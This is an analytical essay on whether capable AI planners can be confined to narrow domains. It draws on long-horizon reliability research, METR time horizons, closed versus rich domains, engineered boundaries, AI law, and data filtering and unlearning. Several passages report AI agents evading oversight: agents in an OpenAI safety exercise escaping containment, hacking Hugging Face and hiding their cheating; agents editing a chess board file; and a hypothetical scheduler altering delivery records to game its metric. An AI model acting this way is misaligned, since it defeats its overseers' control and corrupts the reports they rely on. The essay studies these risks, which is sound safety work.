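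Transformer-XL is rather weak evidence about planning, because using older text to predict the next word is much easier than pursuing a goal for a month. Yudkowsky's other objection is stronger. He pointed out that an attention window doesn't confine an agent to short plans if anything inside the window carries information about earlier events. An agent that can read only today's emails could still follow a month-long plan if it emailed itself instructions for the next day every evening.

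### Small gains at each step

Long tasks are hard partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tiny improvements on short tasks can let a model finish much longer ones.

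| Success at each step | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing | Steps with an 80% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times longer. If the formula fully explained performance on long tasks, an agent would never need to practise them, because becoming more reliable at short ones would be enough.

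The formula underestimates systems that can correct their mistakes. If a system makes an error in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten errors in time, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task. It then has an even chance of completing 693 steps, compared with 69 if it fixed none. Agents seemed to learn to check their results from Surge AI's office tasks, and that habit could therefore help with much longer tasks too.

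But the formula is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69.

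To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on turn 1 even with a perfect record, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because the model has learned to continue text in a likely way, it tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models handled long records better but were no less affected by mistakes in them. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

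Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning could add no more than about six at that accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one error every 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, so the best current ones probably do better.

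A system that fails at a long task may therefore have a good plan and make a mistake while carrying it out. This limit gives a developer little protection, since anything that makes the system more reliable will also lengthen the plans it can complete. But every sum in this experiment takes the same skill, while a month-long project includes work with no equivalent in a single afternoon, such as realising in the third week that a decision made in the first was wrong. Richens and colleagues proved that longer goals also require a more accurate world model. Greater reliability at familiar steps would not supply that model or the ability to recognise earlier mistakes.

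### Training near and testing far

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies systems that learn to reach nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. It explains how this can work using a property called planning invariance. Suppose the best route from London to Edinburgh passes through Leeds. A driver going to Edinburgh should then set off in the same direction as a driver going only to Leeds. A policy is planning-invariant if it always chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route there. Breaking the journey into stages would not help such a policy, because it already acts as if someone had done so.

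Their main theorem concerns policies that choose whichever action leaves the shortest estimated distance to the goal. The estimates must obey the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

which means that going from s to g by way of w can't be shorter than going directly. Distances can differ in the two directions, as they do on one-way streets.

Suppose such a policy always takes the best route between places up to 10 km apart. The best route to a place 20 km away passes through a waypoint about 10 km away. The policy takes the best route to the waypoint, and planning invariance means that it takes the same actions when its goal is the more distant place. The rest of the journey is another 10 km trip, so the policy is optimal for trips of 20 km. The same argument extends this to 40 km, 80 km and eventually the whole map.

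The theorem applies only if the policy has mastered every short trip on the map, so it covers longer journeys through familiar places but not places the policy has never seen. It also requires planning invariance. Myers and colleagues show that a policy without this property can be optimal up to a certain distance and stop being optimal one step further.

Real systems lose some of their success each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the share they keep. They add up the success rate over all distances to get a system's total reach, measured in multiples of the training distance. When η is below one half, the reach is

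1 + η / (1 − 2η),

and when η is one half or more, it is infinite. "Infinite" sounds more impressive than it is. After five doublings, which take a system to 32 times its training distance, a system with η = 0.5 succeeds only 3% of the time. With η = 0.8, it succeeds 33% of the time. Going from one-hour tasks to a 40-hour working week is slightly more than five doublings, so the difference could matter a great deal if office work followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown.

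The experiments suggest that η depends heavily on the system's design. In the simplest one, the researchers recorded short trips through a small grid and estimated longer distances by joining them. If A to B takes three steps and B to C takes four, then A to C takes at most seven. They repeated this until no estimate changed, and the resulting policy was almost perfect on long trips. The method is close to a standard route-finding algorithm, so it's no surprise that it worked. With neural networks on a similar task, a method built around the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, while several others had about 0.5.

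Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals within 10 metres and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods still worked beyond 10 metres, but none did so perfectly. In further tests of up to 50 metres, with a winding maze and a simulated humanoid robot, the method built around the triangle inequality again retained more of its success rate. The Sokoban network's plans also weakened gradually with distance, and they lasted longer after a small adjustment to its weights. In both cases, the length of the training tasks affected performance on longer ones but did not set a firm limit.

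### Carrying knowledge from one task to the next

Robots that walk towards a visible goal don't need the long-term memory that Ngo had in mind. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that kind of memory in *Connect the Dots*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to do several tasks in a row in the same environment and to write itself a note after each one. In their main game, the model crosses a frozen lake full of holes by choosing A, B, C or D. Each letter moves it in a different direction, and the pairing of letters with directions changes between environments. A model that works out the pairing on the first task and writes it down should do much better on the second.

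The training used sequences of four tasks. The reward for each attempt depended on the results of later tasks as well as the current one, so taking useful notes increased the reward. The model's average reward on the first task rose from 0.18 to 0.45, and on the fourth from 0.28 to 0.76.

Before training, the model could already write notes, but by the fourth task it had gained only 0.10 over the first. After training, it gained 0.31. This supports Ngo's view that using memory well is partly a separate skill, because being able to write notes was not enough. Chen and colleagues also tested the model on larger maps and on sequences of eight tasks, longer than those used in training, and it showed a similar pattern of improvement, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

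Eight tasks may not be much harder than four, though, because once the note correctly lists the four directions, the model has little left to remember. A project whose important facts kept changing would better test whether the model's memory skill extends to longer periods.

The model also improved in two domains it hadn't been trained on, a game about combining elements to make new ones and a simulation of everyday work at a computer's command line. But it did no better on later command-line tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with each other. The gain there therefore can't have come from remembering previous tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had become better at keeping track of what it learned within a single task, but they say the cause needs more investigation.

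### How long are the tasks that AI can finish?

The best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to attempt it. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

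The term "time horizon" is a little misleading, because it measures the difficulty of tasks. An agent with a time horizon of 40 hours usually works several times faster than a person, and it doesn't necessarily consider consequences 40 hours ahead. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new problem.

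*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, the longest time horizon was about five hours.

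The exact figures are uncertain, because few tasks are that long and the times humans would need for some of them are guesses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could put the time horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly affected how fast they double.

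Human time is also an imperfect measure of what makes a task hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If its failures were mostly random slips, it should have had roughly even odds on most of these tasks. Many of the tasks it failed probably contained something it couldn't do, however short the rest of the task was.

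Time horizons also vary greatly between domains. METR's main tasks involve software, machine learning and computer security. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to others, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen and mouse. The trends were similar, but the time horizons were very different, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. This variation suggests that knowledge and practice in each domain matter a great deal as well, because if losing track over time were the main obstacle, we might expect a model to have similar time horizons everywhere.

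The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Models may also do worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times those that OpenAI's models complete inside the company, and 41 times for Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the projections and the company data cover different tasks, but METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs.

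### What if developers withheld long training?

METR tests finished models, whose training may have included long tasks, so we can't learn from its results how well the same models would do if they had never practised a task longer than an hour. Developers have good reason to include long tasks, as Surge AI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where computers can check the answers. Long time horizons in software may therefore come partly from training on long software tasks.

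METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Models could learn both from short tasks, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But they may instead have learned to recover from mistakes by practising on tasks long enough for the mistakes to matter, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

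Researchers could test whether staying coherent over long tasks is a separate skill by training two copies of a model on the same kinds of work, for the same total number of steps. One copy would practise only tasks that take people up to an hour, and the other would practise tasks of up to a week. Both would have the same tools and the same place to keep notes. If staying coherent is a separate skill, the copies should do about equally well on one-hour tasks, but the first should fall far behind on week-long tasks. If the first copy nearly kept up, limiting the length of practice would do little to confine a planner. The first copy would still have read about month-long projects in pretraining, so the experiment would test the effect of withholding long practice, but not of withholding all knowledge of long plans.

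## Do real-world tasks have boundaries that can hold a planner?

A developer could rely on the task itself to confine a planner, rather than limiting what it practises or for how long. AlphaZero never had to learn about people, because nothing outside a game of chess could help it win. If other valuable tasks had boundaries as firm as those of chess, a planner could become superhuman at them and still gain nothing from learning about the rest of the world.

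### What makes a domain closed

Suppose we divide the world into the things a planner's model covers, x, and everything else, y. The planner takes an action a, and a score U measures its success. Its domain is closed if it meets two conditions:

- No outside influence: the score depends only on x, and the next x depends only on the current x and a.
- No outside effects: the next y depends only on the current y, whatever the planner does.

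If there is no outside influence, knowing about y can't improve the planner's results. Two situations with the same x offer the same actions, chances of each outcome and scores, so the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other, and training doesn't reward learning about y. If there are no outside effects, even a planner that knew everything about y couldn't change it.

A domain can meet one condition and fail the other. The software that runs a factory may need information only about the factory's valves, but it can still pollute a river. Someone who studies old photographs of stars can't affect the stars, but will do better work by knowing more about them.

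Chess as a formal game is closed. Here x is the position plus a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has moved. The rules determine what each move does and who has won, and the best move against perfect play depends only on x. A chess match between two people meets neither condition, because a tired opponent replies differently and the result affects the players' moods, reputations and finances.

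Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess match. A player could annoy the opponent, drug them, bribe the referee, or switch the pieces while nobody is looking. The agents that edited Palisade Research's board file did something very like switching the pieces. But the list starts with a legal move that this particular opponent is especially likely to misjudge, so a player limited to legal moves can still exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

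Arbital calls a domain that is hard to seal "rich". *Rich domain*, a companion entry, defines a domain as rich for us if we can't search through all the best strategies in it and can't easily prove from its known rules that some event can't happen. Formal chess is far too large to search completely, but we can still prove, for example, that a bishop never moves from a white square to a black one. The entry ranks domains by richness, from noughts and crosses, through chess and Go as formal games, to the human brain, the internet and the whole world. It ranks a real game of noughts and crosses between two people above formal Go, even though the game itself is trivial.

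### The warehouse, in full

Suppose a delivery scheduler has to raise the share of parcels that the company records as arriving on time. The company now records 180 of 200 parcels a day as on time, or 90%. Perfect routes would get six more there on time and bring the figure to 93%. If the scheduler could refuse ten orders that always arrive late, the figure would be 180 out of 190, or nearly 95%, with no change to the routes. If the company began to count parcels up to 15 minutes late as on time, and 12 of the 20 late parcels qualified, the figure would be 96%.

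These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. As a planner's routes get closer to the best possible, more of the remaining improvement has to come from outside the domain of routes. The table shows several ways to get that improvement.

| Way to raise the on-time figure | What the scheduler would need to know | What it would need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Press suppliers to send goods sooner | Which suppliers fear losing the contract, and what would worry them | Send emails |
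| Outbid other firms for trucks | Hire prices, and when rivals need trucks | Spend money |
| Alter the record of late deliveries | Where the company stores delivery times | Edit the database |
| Get a looser definition of "on time" | What the manager would find reasonable | Write reports that the manager reads |
| Refuse awkward orders | Which addresses cause delays | Reject orders |
| Set routes so tight that drivers mark parcels as delivered before they arrive | Possibly nothing about drivers | Write schedules |

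A scheduler with no knowledge of people couldn't work out how to pressure a supplier, but it could alter the records if it had access to them. Even without that access, it could overload the drivers, because it writes their schedules.

Overloading the drivers may not require planning. A scheduler that learns by trial and error might discover that better figures follow tighter routes without representing why. *Rich domain* mentions a similar case in electronics, where an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a clock circuit instead arranged the transistors into a radio. The algorithm had no model of anything, yet its solution relied on signals from outside the circuit. Limiting a system's knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay within the intended domain, though it does prevent the system from deliberately planning its way out.

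However, a planner may not find a way out even if one exists. Ordinary route-planning software has pursued goals like this for decades without pressuring suppliers, because its model doesn't include them. Arbital also notes that a physical connection may be useless to a planner. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but an AI system presumably couldn't use this to cause any effect it wanted. For confinement, it is therefore enough that the planner can't predict and use its effects on the rest of the world, which is a slightly weaker condition than having no outside effects.

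Few jobs are likely to meet even the weaker version. Deliveries, for example, depend on weather, roadworks and customers, and they affect traffic, drivers and rival firms in fairly predictable ways.

### From proofs to work that people judge

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether intellectual work is safer than other work. Ngo distinguished "solving intellectual problems" from "achieving outcomes in the world", and thought AI systems might become much better than people at understanding the world while being much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI system has effects in the world, whatever its designers call the task. He thought an intellectual problem was dangerous when solving it required thinking about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

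Every output has effects, but those effects don't necessarily matter. In a comment on the debate, another researcher gave the example of a program that plays *Pac-Man*. It changes what appears on a screen, but its best possible strategy is harmless. The effects matter if thinking about the task leads a planner to include people in its plan.

A different comment supports Yudkowsky. A system trying to solve a hard chemistry problem has to choose what to do next. It might decide to read an article on boron, but taking over more computers to study boron would also be a step towards a better answer. Nobody knows how to make a powerful system that will reliably take only the first kind of step.

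Ngo and Yudkowsky did agree that some intellectual work is safer than other work. Their examples form a rough scale:

1. Proving theorems when a machine checks the proofs. The system needs no hypotheses about the physical world, and nobody has to understand the result.
2. Analysing data that someone else has already collected, such as the results from a particle collider. The system now has to model something real, but it had no influence on what it observes.
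3. Designing experiments. The system has to find a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses, which means planning to cause particular events.
4. Producing work that people must understand and judge. Success now depends on what people think of the answer.

The two conditions for a closed domain explain most of this order. Machine-checked proof comes close to meeting both. With old collider data, outside knowledge helps, but the analysis can't change the data. An experimenter, however, acts on the thing being studied. When people judge the work, their beliefs help determine the score, so a system could score higher by learning what impresses them.

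Yudkowsky accepted that analysing old data would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that were a simple way to solve the problem. He also couldn't think of a way to prevent a catastrophe using only a system that analysed somebody else's data.

Ngo thought the steps between these kinds of work were gradual. A file of collider results is very different from what a robot sees and hears, and he doubted that a system trained on something like the file would happen to develop a model of itself as an AI in training. This seems right for a system that learns only from collider data. But a language model that analyses the same file has already learned from text about AI systems and the people who train them, so giving it a narrow file does little to confine it.

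### Systems that know nothing about the world

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented that systems without rich data about the physical world are mostly safe, because they lack information about what they would be attacking. Kosoy has proposed classifying AI systems by how they could become dangerous. One of the safest classes contains systems that receive only synthetic data unrelated to the real world, such as a program that learns Go by playing itself or one that proves random mathematical statements. The most dangerous class contains agents, such as a system that trades on the stock market.

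Information can leak into such a system through a bug that lets real data in, or through synthetic data that reflects people's choices, as in a video game whose complicated rules imitate real life. Yudkowsky added that the system might learn too much from its own source code or the computers it runs on. Kosoy accepted this and created a stricter class for systems that avoid the problem, for instance because their design is too simple to reveal much.

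Theorem proving shows how hard it is to find training data that is useful but reveals nothing about the world. Developers could train a prover on random statements in the formal language of set theory, but Kosoy pointed out that these are very hard to prove and that skill at them might not help with interesting theorems. If developers instead use theorems that interest human mathematicians, the choice of theorems reveals something about humans. Kosoy thought there might be a natural class of theorems that people can prove and that isn't specific to humans, but somebody would have to work out how to define it.

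In practice, provers learn from libraries that people wrote, and many train on the library for Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. According to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, this library is beginning to include probability theory and physics, and one research group is writing chemical physics in Lean. A prover trained on this material will learn some facts about the world. But knowing physics would not help it persuade a supplier, and the library would reveal far less about people than an ordinary collection of emails.

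Machine-checked proof also has a small gap in its boundary. The prover is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, and the checker is a program that can have bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that people's trust in such tools is at least somewhat misplaced. A prover that found a bug could succeed without proving anything. That would take it outside mathematics and into software, though still a long way from human affairs.

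Yudkowsky's main objection was that a prover that had never seen a theorem connected with reality would be practically useless for preventing a catastrophe. Another participant disagreed, saying that researchers avoid ideas that depend on statements they expect to be hard to prove, and that a superhuman prover would let them explore those ideas with little effort. That is a real benefit, but it would come from people using the proofs, so what a confined prover could achieve would depend on how quickly those people worked.

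### Can engineers build the boundary?

If a task has no natural boundary, developers may be able to give it one. Safety engineers routinely do this in other fields. A lift won't move while its doors are open, and a clerk who enters a payment often can't approve it. Neither precaution requires good judgement from what it restricts. *AI safety analyse affordances* applies the same approach to AI, judging a system's risks by the ways it can act on the world.

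The warehouse company could allow the scheduler only to read orders and write schedules in a fixed format. Without email, money or access to the delivery records, the scheduler could not press suppliers, hire trucks or change a recorded delivery time. The company could reject any schedule that left out an order, and it could use the vans' satellite positions to check when parcels actually arrived. These measures would address every row in the table except the looser definition of "on time", and the scheduler would write no reports in which it could argue for one.

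The fixed format also helps by limiting how much information the system can convey. The order in which a van visits ten customers carries at most about 22 bits, less than five random letters do. It would be hard to manipulate a manager with so little information, even for a system that understood managers very well. An AI system that writes a ten-page report can convey far more.

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees than a list of permissions. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that machines should act only with a proof of safety that a computer can check. It builds on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's whole-system approach. *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) takes cryptography as its model. Cryptographers made progress by defining exactly what a secure system must do, which let them study each component separately. Similar definitions for language models would clarify what a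 boundary is supposed to stop.

A proof, however, covers only what its assumptions describe. Engineers could prove that the scheduler never writes to the delivery database, but the proof would not cover drivers who mark parcels early unless someone had thought to include them. Arbital describes a related problem, that when people block one way of reaching a goal, the next-best way is often very similar and still open. The company's precautions work because someone listed the ways out beforehand. In a rich domain, by definition, nobody can be sure such a list is complete.

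In 2026, some agents got through boundaries that developers had built. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. The news site Common Dreams reports major security lapses at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

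The assignment in the OpenAI case was not closed, because answers that would improve the agents' results existed outside the exercise. The containment was meant to compensate for this, but it consisted of software, and the agents were good at getting through software. This is strong evidence that developers can't assume a capable agent will treat the edge of its assignment as a limit. It is weaker evidence against engineered boundaries in general. The warehouse scheduler could not have hacked anyone, because its model contained only roads and vans. A boundary is likely to be most reliable when the planner inside it has no skill with whatever the boundary is made of, but language-model agents that write software are skilled with the software used to contain them.

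Permissions also limit an agent less as its job grows. An agent that runs the whole warehouse has to email suppliers and hire trucks, so the company can no longer stop it from pressuring or outbidding others by withholding the tools to do so. The company would have to distinguish a firm email from a threatening one, which takes judgement.

### Has the law found a workable line?

Lawmakers now need to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on the makers of general-purpose models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their makers sell them. A general language model sold only as a delivery scheduler would still count as general-purpose.

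The definition gives no test for generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough one. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines include these examples, all with 10²⁴ operations:

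| What the model does | Meets the rough test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Generates songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

This line is workable for most current models, since makers can estimate computing power and claim an exception for an obviously specialized model. The European Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy and decides doubtful cases individually. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

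But the AI Act's test for general-purpose models measures how many tasks a model can do, which has little to do with whether those tasks are closed. A weather model and a scheduler that overloads drivers could both count as narrow, although only the scheduler can raise its score by changing how people behave. Other parts of the Act may cover such a scheduler, but this test would not identify it. Cicero negotiated with people, but only about moves in Diplomacy, so it might also have counted as narrow.

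A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 goes further and refers to planning directly. It would ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, gives two definitions. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison and that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

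The wording about easy modification addresses a real problem, because a system may be one small change away from an ability it lacks, like Yudkowsky's driver of red cars. But it would be hard to apply fairly, and a developer facing prison would want a clearer test. Only a detailed study of the Sokoban network could have shown how easy it was to lengthen its plans.

The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit systems that can subvert shutdown commands. An ability like this is more closely tied to danger than the number of tasks a model can do, and a narrow system could have it too. But whether a system can avoid shutdown depends partly on its permissions and the software around it, so the same model might be legal at one company and illegal at another.

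Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors might not see this as an objection, since Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when announcing the bill. But the precursor traits would not distinguish the systems permitted today from the future systems the bill would forbid. A company that wanted to keep its agents legal would have to remove abilities they already have.

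## Can a capable planner be built for one domain only?

Developers can make a planner that lacks certain abilities either by training it so that it never acquires them or by removing them from a general model afterwards. People have proposed several designs of each kind, which differ in which abilities they withhold and how easily someone could restore those abilities.

### Training on science alone

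Yudkowsky hoped to limit a powerful system to engineering and keep it away from human psychology and writing AI code. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had already described a similar design in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). His "STEM AI" would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. The design mainly withholds knowledge of people, and a system without that knowledge would be much less able to trick anyone.

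Hubinger thought such a system could still be extremely valuable, because solving problems like protein folding requires no understanding of human psychology and could bring huge economic benefits. But it could not help researchers align other AI systems, since that requires thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that made advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

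The design could fail if its training data revealed too much about people. Abstract physics problems reveal little about them, but practical engineering problems reveal much more, because a bridge has to suit its drivers and a drug has to suit patients who forget to take it. Another risk, which Hubinger points out, is that a system that considers only science problems could still create another model that considers everything else. For example, it might design a better learning algorithm, which could then learn about people from whatever data it received. He suggests preventing the system from searching internally for plans, or allowing only search that ignores later consequences. Preventing all search would also remove the planning ability that developers wanted.

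Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a stricter version, an AI that may model minds, including its own, only with a few simple, approved models. One way to build it would be to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people partly affect. Prices, traffic and deliveries depend on people, so a delivery planner would trigger this detector constantly. Another way would be to have humans approve each new subject before the system could think about it, but if it took up a new subject every second, somebody would have to check each one.

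A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter adds that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. That seems right, but developers would still have more time to find the fault if the system couldn't model people.

### Many services instead of one agent

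In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a particular job. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, but no single system would need to do everything. A warehouse might have one service to plan routes, another to forecast orders and a third to draft letters to suppliers. A manager would read the results and decide what to do.

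This arrangement mostly keeps each planner from using the others' knowledge and tools. The route planner can't use the letter writer to put pressure on a supplier, because only the manager connects them. The easiest way to undo the arrangement is to replace the manager with a language-model agent, which could plan across all the services, however narrow each one is. The agent would work faster than a manager and probably cost less, so the company would have an obvious reason to switch. Many agents already use specialised software this way, as when a general model runs Stockfish.

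### Keeping a subject out of the training data

Developers who want the benefits of a general language model could filter a particular subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. For the last phase of training, they also tried a milder filter, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

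The models trained on the remaining text had 6.9 billion parameters. When they couldn't compare a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance on questions about the missing biology. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. To see whether someone could undo the filtering, the researchers trained the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the missing biology. The models resisted relearning it throughout, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

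In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They filtered single words and phrases out of the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was one-thirtieth. The word-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though all of these models were tiny by current standards.

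These are the best results so far for confining a general model, but they concern subjects with their own vocabulary. "Catheter", for example, is almost always a medical word. Knowledge of how people respond to flattery, threats or polite requests has no such vocabulary, and it appears throughout novels, news reports and ordinary emails. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of its data, but not for broad tendencies such as using toxic language. Knowing how to influence people is probably more like a broad tendency. A developer who tried to filter it out would have to remove much of the text that teaches a model to read and write.

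### Taking a subject out afterwards

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One well-known method, RMU, trains a model so that its activations become random on text about the unwanted subject but stay the same on other text. This takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining, but the knowledge often comes back quickly.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) tried to make knowledge easier to remove by controlling where a network stores it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the network for biology. Articles that a classifier labelled as biology could change only that part. The researchers switched it off for articles confidently labelled as non-biology, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero and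 measured how much biology text each version needed to become as good at biology as a normal model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after normal training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving part of the network, then deleting it | 92 million tokens |

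Relearning was no slower with the reserved part than with strict filtering, but the reserved part is less affected by labelling mistakes, because unlabelled text about a subject tends to change the part of the network that already deals with that subject. However, using a reserved part made training on everything else about 6% less efficient.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Its method moves hazardous knowledge into a group of sub-networks that developers can remove. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a way to stop a released model from learning a forbidden subject. The method pushes the input to selected units so far below zero that almost no training signal passes through them.

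All of these methods target knowledge. Removing a skill, such as planning in one domain, may be harder, because networks don't normally store each skill in its own place. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two unrelated groups of puzzles, then deleted as many units as they could without permanently losing skill at the first group. Often the network could still recover some of its skill at the second group, though this varied with its random starting settings. Removing the second skill worked much better if they first trained the network further on the first group, with a penalty that favoured using fewer units. They could then delete more of the network, and the second skill didn't come back.

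Michaud and colleagues also cut down a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise in Python code. With some retraining, the smaller model regained most of the performance it had lost. But deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of units for Python. The experiment shows how to make a good specialist, but it didn't test what else the smaller model could still do, so it doesn't show whether the model's abilities were confined to Python.

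### Does a narrow skill need broad training?

The same study found a reason why training on one domain alone might not work. In each puzzle, a network had to tell whether a certain set of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Four easy puzzles used four digits each, and a hard one used all 16 of those digits. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard puzzle alone learned it, even after two billion examples. A network probably learns to solve each group of four first and then combines the four answers.

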